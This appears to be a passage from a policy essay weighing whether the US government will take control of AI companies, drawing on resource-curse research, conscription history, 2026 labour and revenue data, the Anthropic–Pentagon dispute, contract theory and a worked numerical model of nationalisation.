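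The American AI industry of 2026 resembles the oil industry before the 1970s in that a valuable resource is in private hands and the government collects only part of the proceeds. If ownership matters as much as these studies suggest, large government shareholdings, very heavy taxes on AI profits or nationalisation would bring the country closer to the conditions for a rentier state. A power to delay the release of a model would not, because it raises no money. Forms of state control that finance the government therefore carry a risk to democracy that a veto does not.

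Private ownership could still endanger democracy, because a government that could raise little revenue from either AI or wages might have to accept the companies' terms. We can't tell from the oil studies what would happen then, because workers in other industries kept their value when foreign companies held the oil.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. Oil provides about 30% of its public revenue, and its sovereign wealth fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine. Yet the country remains one of the world's most secure democracies. The economist Steinar Holden, whom they quote, points out that when oil was discovered, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, little corruption, working courts and an active press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019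 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already highly democratic did not.

Ross similarly saw no clear effect of large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. In his model, a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Part of this difference follows from the form of his equation, in which the same sum of money has a smaller effect on a richer country, so the difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, give further examples of democracies that did well with resource wealth. Canada and the United States both industrialised partly on resource revenues, and oil arguably helped to finance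 decades of democracy in Venezuela.

This is encouraging for the United States, whose democracy is also older than its windfall. But Norway also had reasons to keep its citizens productive. About 70% of its public revenue still came from sources other than oil, its businesses needed skilled workers, and its army relied on conscripts. Norway's example shows that a democracy can manage a very large windfall, but not that one would last if its citizens had nothing to offer except their votes.

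Autocracies with similar oil wealth have treated their citizens very differently. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers who feared an uprising built a welfare state to prevent one.

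Oman's citizens received a share of the wealth but did not gain control of the government, so this is not democratisation. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw such payments, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove the threat that led him to make them. China's use of AI against unrest is the nearest current evidence on the second point.

### Did armies of citizens win the vote?

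Drago and Laine take an ancient example of the military argument from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, and this elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell. The example is suggestive but selective, since Roman emperors also used iron-armed infantry to conquer territory.

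*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) provides more systematic evidence, using data on the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew greatly in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and supply millions of men. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when missiles and aircraft could deliver explosives accurately from a distance and huge armies became less useful. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made little difference to the level of mobilisation. Technology can evidently change how many soldiers a state wants, but the study is about army size, so a separate argument is needed to connect soldiers with votes.

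*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning to soldiers. A mass army is effective only if its conscripts are willing to fight hard, so the elite has a reason to offer them a share of the country's wealth. The conscripts doubt a promise to pay them after the war, because the elite will need them less then. The vote would be more convincing because it would let them pass the redistribution themselves.

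In the model, the elite makes concessions when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is small, the elite doesn't need the soldiers enough to give anything up. If the threat is very large and lasting, the elite will keep needing the soldiers, so the soldiers can trust its promises without having the vote.

Some extensions of the vote fit this account. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for Vietnam. But Prussia had general conscription from 1814 and still elected its state parliament until 1918 under a system that gave the rich far more weight than the poor. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. Military service seems to have strengthened a group's claim to the vote in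 some countries, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient.

The decline of mass armies is also a partial test of what happens when states stop needing them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from former conscripts. Many other countries became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, as large armies were losing their value. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that the vote is hard to withdraw, and suggests that it can outlast the need that produced it.

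The record counts against the simplest form of the objection, but it covers only governments that stopped needing conscripts. Those governments still depended on their citizens' work and taxes, and their smaller professional armies were still made up of people who could disobey. An army of autonomous weapons would be a much greater change than the move from conscripts to volunteers.

### How much work had AI replaced by late 2026?

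Studies disagree about whether AI has already reduced the demand for workers, but none shows it replacing workers on the scale that the objection requires. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no similar loss across the whole workforce. The gap may also have other causes, because the businesses that adopt AI fastest may have been cutting junior jobs anyway.

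*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours in Denmark. The study combined surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Its data end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could work alone for hours, so it is weak evidence about 2026. Irwin and colleagues want governments to prepare for large losses of tax revenue, but they also write that it is not yet clear whether there will be mass unemployment.

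Public revenue is a more direct measure of how much a state needs its workers. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share that comes from companies. In the average OECD country, all corporate taxes together provided 11.5% of government revenue in 2022, compared with the 30% that Norway gets from oil and the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets. AI companies paid only a small part of that 11.5%. Militaries use AI to help with planning and intelligence, but no country has replaced most of its soldiers with machines.

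The premise was therefore still a forecast at the end of 2026. It was closer to the truth for junior office workers than for nurses, electricians or infantry, and Drago and Laine expect physical work to last longer because robots lag behind software. Kulveit and colleagues think that employers and workers will stop investing in skills before machines can fully replace them, which would fit with weak hiring of young people. They also present a simple model in which wages rise at first, as AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is right, healthy wages in 2026 are no evidence against the objection, and a government might not know that it will be able to do without its workers until shortly before it can.

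## Why would a state take control of its AI companies?

A government may want to control an AI company long before machines can replace its workers and soldiers. It only has to believe that AI will decide who wins wars. The argument for state control then reduces to three premises:

1. AI is becoming decisive for military power.
2. A state will not let a private party withhold such power from it, or misuse it.
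3. A state can overpower any company on its territory.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a government that objects to what a company does, and could overpower it, may have a less drastic remedy, such as buying from a competitor or banning one particular use. The argument needs the further premise that nothing short of control would be enough, and most of the good objections are to that premise.

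### Spies, rivals and angry voters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people.) In *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He thinks a private company couldn't stop Chinese spies from copying a superintelligence's weights, and that competition might push the company to neglect safety. He also thinks a chief executive who alone commanded a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Aschenbrenner doesn't think the state has to own anything. The companies might work for the Defense Department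 as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge "voluntarily" into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is more concerned about a domestic rival to the government. He published *Anthropic and Alignment* in March 2026, after Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, he reasons that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. Thompson argues that if AI is that powerful, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military. In his view,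 it must therefore leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson admits that current models are obviously not this powerful, but he bases his argument on where Amodei thinks they are heading.

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. Futurism reports that in March 2026 he warned of nationalisation if Silicon Valley takes everyone's white-collar jobs and also refuses to serve the military. He didn't explain how this would happen, but presumably a company that has taken voters' jobs and looks unpatriotic will have few defenders when someone proposes to nationalise it. State control would then come about democratically. The evidence of 2026 gave little support to either half of the warning. Job losses were small, and Americans did not seem to resent companies for refusing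 to serve the military. Wiblin (2026) cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour letting AI companies restrict military use as to favour letting the military use the tools however it wants.

Futurism quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

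### Aschenbrenner's dates at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner gave dates for several steps on the way to a government project, so readers can check his timeline against events.

| What he expected | When | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | Roughly right: the latest run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $131 billion |
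| Washington debates a Manhattan Project for AI | 2026–27 | Partly: officials use the phrase, but for a largely private effort |
| The leading companies merge into a national effort | By 2027–28 | Not yet: they still compete, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public |
| Congress pays trillions for chips and power | By 2027–28 | Not yet: private companies pay for most of it |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026–28 | No public sign of it |

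He correctly predicted the spending but has so far been wrong about who would pay for it. A few listed companies are funding most American AI development. President Trump and the Department of Energy have repeatedly called this development "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to Angry Planet's *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*, although the original was a secret army programme.

The government did become more involved that year, mainly by restricting one model and arranging voluntary tests of others. Aschenbrenner had already dismissed such measures. He thought regulation might suit slow AI development but couldn't keep up once AI systems were improving themselves.

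Aschenbrenner's prediction has two more years to run. It also depends on his forecast for AI itself, which *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) challenged within two months of publication. If AGI comes later than he expects, the government project presumably will too. He also expects the government to do very little and then act all at once, as it did in March 2020, when Congress took only weeks to appropriate more than a tenth of national income for the Covid crisis. Little government action in 2026 is therefore poor evidence against him, but this also makes his prediction hard to test before the deadline. A fair test would be whether, at the end of 2028, the government directs the research of the leading companies or only reviews their products.

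### Is AI more like a weapon or like electricity?

The first premise is a forecast about systems that nobody has yet built. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence may be a "wonder weapon" that gets past an enemy's cyber defences and disables its command systems. If so, the comparison with nuclear weapons is reasonable. In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*, Nvidia's Huang objects that a billion people have Nvidia's chips and that he recommends them to his family, but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. He was answering Amodei, who had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Nvidia wants to sell those chips. Huang's reply shows that a chip in a home computer is harmless, but this is little evidence about a model trained on many thousands of chips.

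Dwarkesh Patel makes a better objection in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI resembles industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. Industrialisation also produced aerial bombing and chemical weapons, but free societies banned or regulated particular uses rather than giving the government command of every factory. He would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and limit what the government itself may do with it. His history is a little generous to democracies, which directed much of their industry during the world wars, though they gave up most of that power afterwards.

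If AI is like a weapon, a state will want to decide who may possess a capable model. If it is like electricity, the state will regulate dangerous uses and make sure that the supply doesn't fail. It may also own the companies or set their prices, as many governments do with power companies. Governments do this through energy ministries and civilian regulators, so the comparison with electricity is a stronger argument against military control than against state control.

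Some technologies have both civilian and military uses. Aschenbrenner notes that Boeing may sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells airliners freely. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* uses similar examples against him, such as the largely private supply chain for bombers and submarines. It argues that the state can keep protecting its secret applications of AI without locking down general models, if those models contain no information about them. One reader replied that AI has a choke point that electricity and aerospace lack, because if training the model is the hard part, a thief who copies the weights has most of what matters.

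The reply is right about surveillance, where the danger lies more in the data and the agency that holds it than in the general model, but not about cyberattacks. Nobody can turn an airliner into a stealth bomber by giving it new instructions, but a sufficiently capable model might repair software for one customer and attack it for another. Much of the danger of cyberattacks therefore lies in the general model, and there is a case for controlling it.

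### Could the state manage without control?

An army has a problem if its supplier can switch off a weapon in wartime. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from the investment firm a16z, imagines a private company that sells atomic bombs with a kill switch and promises to use the switch responsibly. Patel agrees that no army should accept such terms and says that, as defence secretary, he would probably have turned down Anthropic's contract. But turning it down would have been enough to solve the problem, because half a dozen competitors could have supplied a model instead.

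Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, told EconTalk (2026) that only Anthropic's language model was available on classified systems when the dispute began. The department therefore did depend on a single supplier for that work for a time, but by mid-March it had an agreement in principle to use OpenAI's models on those systems too. Even before that, according to Wiblin, the contract did not allow Anthropic to cut the military off suddenly.

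The state may not need the leading companies for some purposes, such as mass surveillance. Patel estimates that having a model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, at 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens. He expects the price to fall tenfold annually, and he expects freely downloadable models to be good enough for the job soon. This is a threat to liberty, as he says, but it also removes one motive for taking over a company, because a government has little reason to coerce a supplier when it can download a substitute.

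Changing suppliers is less likely to resolve a state's fear that AI will be misused. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion) that a state must have a monopoly on force to make laws at all. American law doesn't let a private citizen own a nuclear bomb. Smith writes that if Anthropic alone possessed a superintelligence that obeyed it, its CEO, Dario Amodei, would be "the Emperor of Earth", and no government could be expected to permit that. He thinks the company could only submit or try to overthrow the state.

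Smith moves too quickly from the state's monopoly on force to state control of companies. A monopoly on force is a monopoly on using it, not on making weapons. Lockheed Martin builds missiles but has no right to fire them, and the government has not had to take over the firm to keep it that way. The distinction between making a weapon and using it might not hold for a superintelligence, because a company has to run the system to develop it, and running it might be enough to use it as a weapon. Smith's argument is therefore strong if AI can defeat an army and much weaker for the models of 2026. Even in the strong case, Patel thinks nobody is qualified to own such a system, and he doesn't see why the Pentagon or the White House would be a safer owner than a company.

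The least controversial premise is that the state has more force than an AI company. Patel lists ways a president can hurt such a company without using armed force. The federal government issues permits for the power stations that data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and has contracts with the companies that supply the AI company's chips and funding. The government could ruin a company this way, but that would not make the company produce good models. If the government destroyed Anthropic, as in one of Thompson's alternatives, it would eliminate a rival but also lose a supplier. Patel also suspects that if AI becomes part of every product, technology companies that have to choose between their AI supplier and a small defence contract will drop the contract.

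According to Ball, foreign customers can trust Microsoft partly because it is separate from the American government, while they assume that large Chinese technology companies serve the Chinese military. Each time the American government coerces a company, it makes American companies look more like the Chinese ones, which gives foreign customers less reason to trust them.

### Does predicting coercion excuse it?

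Thompson told TBPN, a technology talk show, that his essay described what governments do and did not recommend it. He regretted not saying so in the essay. He meant that Anthropic's position was "intolerable" to people with power. Aschenbrenner also calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", although he spends much of the chapter arguing that a government project is the only sane choice.

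Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Thompson's essay goes from describing what is predictable to treating it as acceptable. He also rejects the charge that Anthropic was naive to resist. A company may know that the government will retaliate and still judge that it can win in court, and a victory would protect other companies too.

He then asks whether Thompson's argument explains what the government did. Officials who thought that AI companies were building something like private nuclear arsenals would have dealt with the whole industry, worried about leaks to China and asked Congress for legislation. Instead they punished one company over a contract, and accepted OpenAI's conditions for ending a contract though they had supposedly found the same conditions intolerable from Anthropic. This is good evidence about the officials' motives in March 2026, but weaker evidence about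 the months that followed. The Fable 5 restriction and the testing arrangement in June were about the dangers of the models themselves, which is closer to what Thompson's theory predicts.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, says that Anthropic's position is undemocratic. Wiblin reports his argument that even a contract forbidding the targeting of innocent civilians gives the supplier some say over who counts as a civilian, which elected leaders should decide. Wiblin answers that democracy also requires the freedom to refuse work one thinks wrong. The two claims are compatible. Voters and their representatives should decide how the army fights, but it doesn't follow that they may destroy a business that won't help. In an essay that Noahpinion quotes, Ball says the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain publicly why such limits were unacceptable.

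Much of this quarrel exists because Congress has not acted. Amodei, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, argues that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Thompson agrees, and would like Anthropic to sell to the government while Congress passes a surveillance law. Without one, he says, a private executive decides. Ball points out that the department's demand for "all lawful use" has the opposite problem, because the administration decides what is lawful until a court stops it. Neither arrangement gives the public much control of AI.

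### From state control to military control

If all the premises are true, including the one about less drastic remedies, they imply that some part of the state will take control, but not which part. Aschenbrenner uses "the government", "the national security state" and the Defense Department interchangeably. He should have been more careful, because his own favourite comparison is with nuclear weapons, and in 1946 Congress transferred their production from the army to a civilian commission.

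Military control of an AI company is compatible with complete civilian control of the military. Civilian control means that elected leaders and their appointees decide whether to fight and with what forces and budget, and that officers carry out their lawful orders. In the United States, the president is commander-in-chief, a civilian heads the Department of War, and Congress votes the money. These rules exist to stop soldiers from governing civilians. They do little to limit a defence ministry's reach into the economy, because civilians run the ministry too. According to Ball, Emil Michael, a Senate-confirmed political appointee, decided that the department could not accept Anthropic's restrictions.

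Civilian control can also exist on paper while hardly any civilians know what is going on. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of an AI project. He trusts the government's chain of command partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. Yet Patel expects AI to make up nearly all of the military workforce within 20 years. If he is right, the AI project could replace the generals Aschenbrenner is counting on to refuse such orders.

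A defence ministry is often the first to act because it is a large customer whose needs conflict with a supplier's rules. Companies seldom object to officials using their models to review contracts, but the Department of War had also bought Anthropic's model for classified work, which Ball says could include analysing intelligence and recommending targets. The department can also use existing law without waiting for Congress. It threatened Anthropic with both the Defense Production Act and a supply-chain-risk designation, which labels a supplier a security risk and bars it from certain federal contracts. Thompson said on TBPN that he had not understood the department's interest in domestic surveillance until he learned that it includes the National Security Agency.

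Defence and intelligence officials think about threats as part of their job. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* predicts that they will take AGI seriously before politicians do. It describes a scenario in which control begins with a couple of officials who visit each leading company and unofficially ask to follow its progress.

The ministry doesn't gain control of AI companies just by acting first. A supply-chain-risk designation covers only the ministry's own purchases and the work that other contractors do for it. A restriction on release, like the one on Fable 5, affects every customer, and civilian officials normally handle export controls. In peacetime, the military is therefore most likely to control the models that armies and spies use, while civilian officials decide what everyone else may have. A long war could end that division, because the armed forces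 would then lay claim to the chips and researchers that everyone else uses.

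## Why would a state leave AI companies in private hands?

A government that already decides what an AI company releases and supplies may gain little by owning it. As the owner, it would have to pay for the company, run it and answer for its mistakes. Most of the reasons for leaving the company in private hands come from these burdens.

### What private owners do for the government

The government can tax a private company's profits without paying for its engineers or electricity. The owners bear most of any losses, although they can usually deduct them from later profits and so pay less tax. Fortune (2026) called a public stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". When that article appeared in June, only Anthropic was close to a profitable quarter. For now, private ownership mainly spares the government losses, because the companies have little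 profit to tax.

Private investors also pay for the data centres, so Congress did not have to vote for any of the capital spending that the four large technology companies planned for 2026. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* cites a St. Louis Fed analysis that attributed about 38% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending. Some economists dispute the figure, but no elected government would want to frighten off investment on that scale, and seizing one company might frighten investors in the others. A state can also pay for computing without owning the companies that use it. In China, according to Fortune (2026), the government provides the computing while the companies compete for investment and customers.

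Buying a leading company would be expensive. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Borrowing that much at 4% would cost the government $60 billion a year in interest, about three-quarters of the company's revenue run rate. The government would also have to honour, renegotiate or cancel Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, although *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) proposes giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". The Cairo Review adds that a takeover would raise questions of liability, intellectual property and antitrust law that nobody could settle quickly.

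A government that takes over an AI company can't make its researchers stay. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says America has roughly 2,000 AI researchers. He gave no source, and he was complaining that most of them share what he considers an almost religious view of AI's dangers. If he is even roughly right, a nationalised company would depend on a small group of people, many of whom have strong opinions about what AI should be used for. They could easily move to a competitor if the state took over one company, but leaving would be much harder if it took over the whole industry.

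Fear of losing to China has already limited much milder forms of control than a takeover. In May, Trump was about to sign an earlier version of the June executive order on testing models before release, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had phoned to argue that the order's 90-day review would slow American companies down. The version Trump signed cut the review period to 30 days. But the same fear could become a reason to nationalise the companies if officials came to believe, as Aschenbrenner does, that a merged national effort would be faster than competing companies.

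Foreign customers may distrust a supplier that belongs to a government. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, predicted that nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by the state, and compared this to American distrust of Huawei. But state control without ownership can also drive away foreign customers, as Ball warned, which weakens the case for preferring control to ownership on these grounds. Before Trump had said anything that day about public stakes, Simon Koser, who co-founded an AI start-up, told Buntz that Europeans might prefer Mistral, a French company.

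A private company also takes the blame when something goes wrong. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, favours holding companies responsible for products that fail safety standards over regulating AI before its release, according to BOL News. If the government owned the company, officials would be investigating their own colleagues. This advantage shrinks as the state becomes more involved, because a government that has tested a model before release will have to explain why it missed a fault.

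### Why companies accept state influence

The Cairo Review points out that AI companies need the state's help with chips, power, permits, procurement and access to foreign markets. Permits may matter more to them than military contracts, because a data centre can't earn money without electricity.

Some companies want protection from rivals. Anthropic's Amodei has pressed for export controls that would keep Chinese developers behind, which would help his company and, in his view, the democracies. Michael is suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), he describes companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals don't get there first. He may be right to suspect some of them, but a company could sincerely fear an arms race and also profit from rules that end it.

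A company may even offer the state shares. According to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), White House officials had spent more than a year discussing with Altman a plan for OpenAI to donate equity to the government. A government that held the shares would have a reason to help OpenAI in a crisis, and perhaps to favour it over competitors. Concessions can also prevent something worse. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted by Futurism, suggested in March that an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon might relieve the pressure on the whole industry.

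### What a contract can't specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so. If contracts could cover every eventuality, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could specify exactly what it wanted. But real contracts leave some situations out, and the owner decides what to do in those situations.

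Their main example is a prison. Its manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*), for instance because cheaper guards are worse at preventing violence. The manager can also put effort *i* into improvements worth *β*(*i*). Each unit of effort costs 1, and each further unit achieves less than the last. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, but must negotiate payment for an improvement and receives half its value. A state employee needs permission for either and receives half of a fraction *λ* of the net gain. *λ* is low if the state could carry out the idea without that employee.

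| | Cost-cutting continues until | Improvement continues until |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′ − *b*′ = 1 | *β*′ = 1 |
| Private owner | *c*′ = 1 | *β*′ = 2 |
| State employee | *c*′ − *b*′ = 2/*λ* | *β*′ = 2/*λ* |

The dashes mark the effect of one more unit of effort, so the manager stops sooner when the number on the right is higher. A private owner cuts costs too far because they ignore the damage to quality, while a state employee puts too little effort into everything. Private ownership is therefore better where improvements matter a lot and where a contract or competition can limit harmful cost-cutting.

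Improvement matters far more in AI than in prisons, which favours private ownership. But an AI company could also save money on safety tests or on protecting its model weights from spies, and a government would find it hard to specify in advance how much of either is enough. The theory also gives less support to private ownership where scientists are irreplaceable, because *λ* is then close to 1 and a state employee would work as hard on improvements as a private owner. The state would lose this effort only if something, such as civil-service pay rules, prevented it from rewarding its scientists.

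Hart, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that there is a strong case for private weapons production and a very strong case for public armed forces. Smith's argument does not include this distinction between making a weapon and using it, and a company that trains a model and also runs it for the army does both.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about gaps in a contract. In February, Michael gave the example of a drone swarm attacking a military base too fast for humans to react (Breaking Defense, 2026). A ban on fully autonomous weapons might or might not cover an automatic defence against the swarm, and an army would greatly value the power to decide. The department's demand for "all lawful use" would have given it that power without owning any shares in Anthropic. Anthropic would still have decided what to build next, whereas an owner could direct that too.

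### Bargains that go out of date

Even a good contract may not last. Raymond Vernon, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), described what became known as the obsolescing bargain between a government and a foreign investor. Before a company digs a mine, it can demand generous terms, because the government needs its money and skill and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable. Once the mine is profitable, the company can't take it away, local people have learned to run it, and the terms look far too generous, so the government demands more.

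Data centres are as exposed to this as mines are. Models are less exposed, because they go out of date quickly and the government will want the next one. Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea outside mining in 1987, using data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that bargaining power mattered, but did not inevitably shift towards the host government as it had in the resource industries. An AI company's bargain with the state should hold as long as the company keeps producing better models that the state can't get elsewhere. If progress stopped, or if freely available models caught up, the company's bargaining position would be much more like a mining company's.

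*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examines when governments seize oil companies. In its model, a private company runs the oil industry more efficiently than the state would, so a government that nationalises it gains profits now but gives up some future revenue. When the oil price is high, the immediate profits can outweigh the later loss, and rulers who face few checks can seize them more easily.

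A study of nationalisations around the world between 1960 and 2006 found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. Both results held after controlling for differences between countries that don't change over time.

An AI boom resembles a high oil price, so by this reasoning a government is most tempted to nationalise AI companies when the industry is most valuable. American courts and legislators make nationalisation less likely. The comparison is also limited because the oil companies in the study were foreign, whereas many shareholders of American AI companies are American voters. And since a boom raises a company's market price, a government that has to pay that price gains much less from nationalising during a boom.

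### A worked example

A simple model combines these incentives. Suppose an AI company produces a commercial surplus of *S* = 100 a year, and the state takes a share *t* = 0.25 of it in tax. The company could also provide the state with military and intelligence services worth *V* = 50, but it refuses some uses and supplies only a share *a* = 0.8 of that value. If the state seizes the company, it receives the whole surplus and all the services, but worse management and departing staff reduce the value of both by a share *w* = 0.4. The state also pays *C* = 40 a year in compensation.

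Private ownership gives the state *tS* + *aV*, and seizure gives it (1 − *w*)(*S* + *V*) − *C*. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Private ownership | Seizure | Better for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 65 | 50 | Private ownership |
| Company supplies less, *a* = 0.4 | 45 | 50 | Seizure |
| No compensation, *C* = 0 | 65 | 90 | Seizure |
| High security value, *V* = 200 | 185 | 140 | Private ownership |
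| *V* = 200 and *a* = 0.4 | 105 | 140 | Seizure |
| *V* = 200 and *C* = 0 | 185 | 180 | Private ownership, narrowly |

In the starting case, compensation protects the company from seizure only if it costs the state at least 25 a year. A ruler who can avoid paying will seize the company immediately. The assumed cost of 40 a year is roughly what the state would pay to finance a purchase at full market price. The owners keep 75 a year after tax, which investors who want a 10% return would value at 750, and a government that borrowed 750 at 5% would pay 37.5 a year. Nationalisation looks cheap on these terms because taxpayers take over the risk that the profits will disappear.

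As *V* grows, tax and compensation matter less. Each additional unit of security value gives the state *a* under private ownership and 1 − *w* under seizure. When *V* is large, the state therefore gains from seizure only if the share the company withholds, 1 − *a*, is larger than the share the state would waste, *w*. If the company cooperates and the state would waste much of the value, private ownership becomes more attractive as the technology becomes more important to national security. This is a problem for arguments like Aschenbrenner's and Smith's, which infer the need for control from the power of the technology.

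The state's expectation of *a* may also change suddenly. In March, Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was and that they might lose access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). In the model, a higher *V* and a lower expected *a* both strengthen the case for seizure, but the Pentagon looked for other suppliers instead. By May it had made deals with Nvidia, SpaceX and others, and Michael was calling it irresponsible to depend on a single partner (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*). The state's decision depends on the share of *V* it can get from the whole industry, and competition keeps that share high even if one company refuses.

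A company that understands the model will also avoid provoking a seizure. With everything else at its starting value, the state is indifferent between seizing the company and leaving it private when the company supplies half of what the state wants (*a* = 0.5). The company therefore has a reason to supply at least that much, so a believable threat of nationalisation can make nationalisation unnecessary.

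The weakest part of the example is *w*. Nobody has measured how much value an AI company would lose under state ownership, because no government has nationalised a leading one. At *w* = 0.2 the state would get 80 from seizure and would prefer it even in the starting case.

### Can the state get what it wants without ownership?

The example leaves out the option the United States has mostly chosen, which is to leave the company private and press it to cooperate. If that pressure raises *a* to 0.95 but drives away customers worth a tenth of the commercial surplus, the state gets 22.5 in tax and 47.5 in security. The total of 70 is more than it would get from either seizure or private ownership without pressure.

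Cheng and Katzke argued in 2024 that the United States could and would satisfy its national security concerns in nearly all scenarios without fully nationalising AI companies, which would be a last resort. They list thirteen groups of measures it could use instead, many with a precedent. For example, the government could station permanent staff inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants, or require approval for large training runs. They expect the government to combine such measures gradually as the dangers grow. They also point out that Google, Microsoft and Meta have built AI deep into their other businesses, so the state could not easily take over the AI without the rest.

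Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. The government restricted Fable 5 without buying anything. Military Times (2026) reports that in June, Michael credited OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" with agreeing to help find weaknesses in systems such as electricity grids and hospitals. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Trump had already put similar pressure on defence contractors, telling them to stop buying back their own shares and to limit their chief executives' pay.

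But the government did not get everything it wanted from Anthropic. In November, months after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, Michael was still complaining that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon did not use Claude, Anthropic's model, for the things the company refused to do. The state could accept this because other companies would do the work. Cheng and Katzke's claim is therefore well supported for an industry with several good suppliers, but it has not been tested in the harder case where one company is far ahead of the others and refuses the state's demands.

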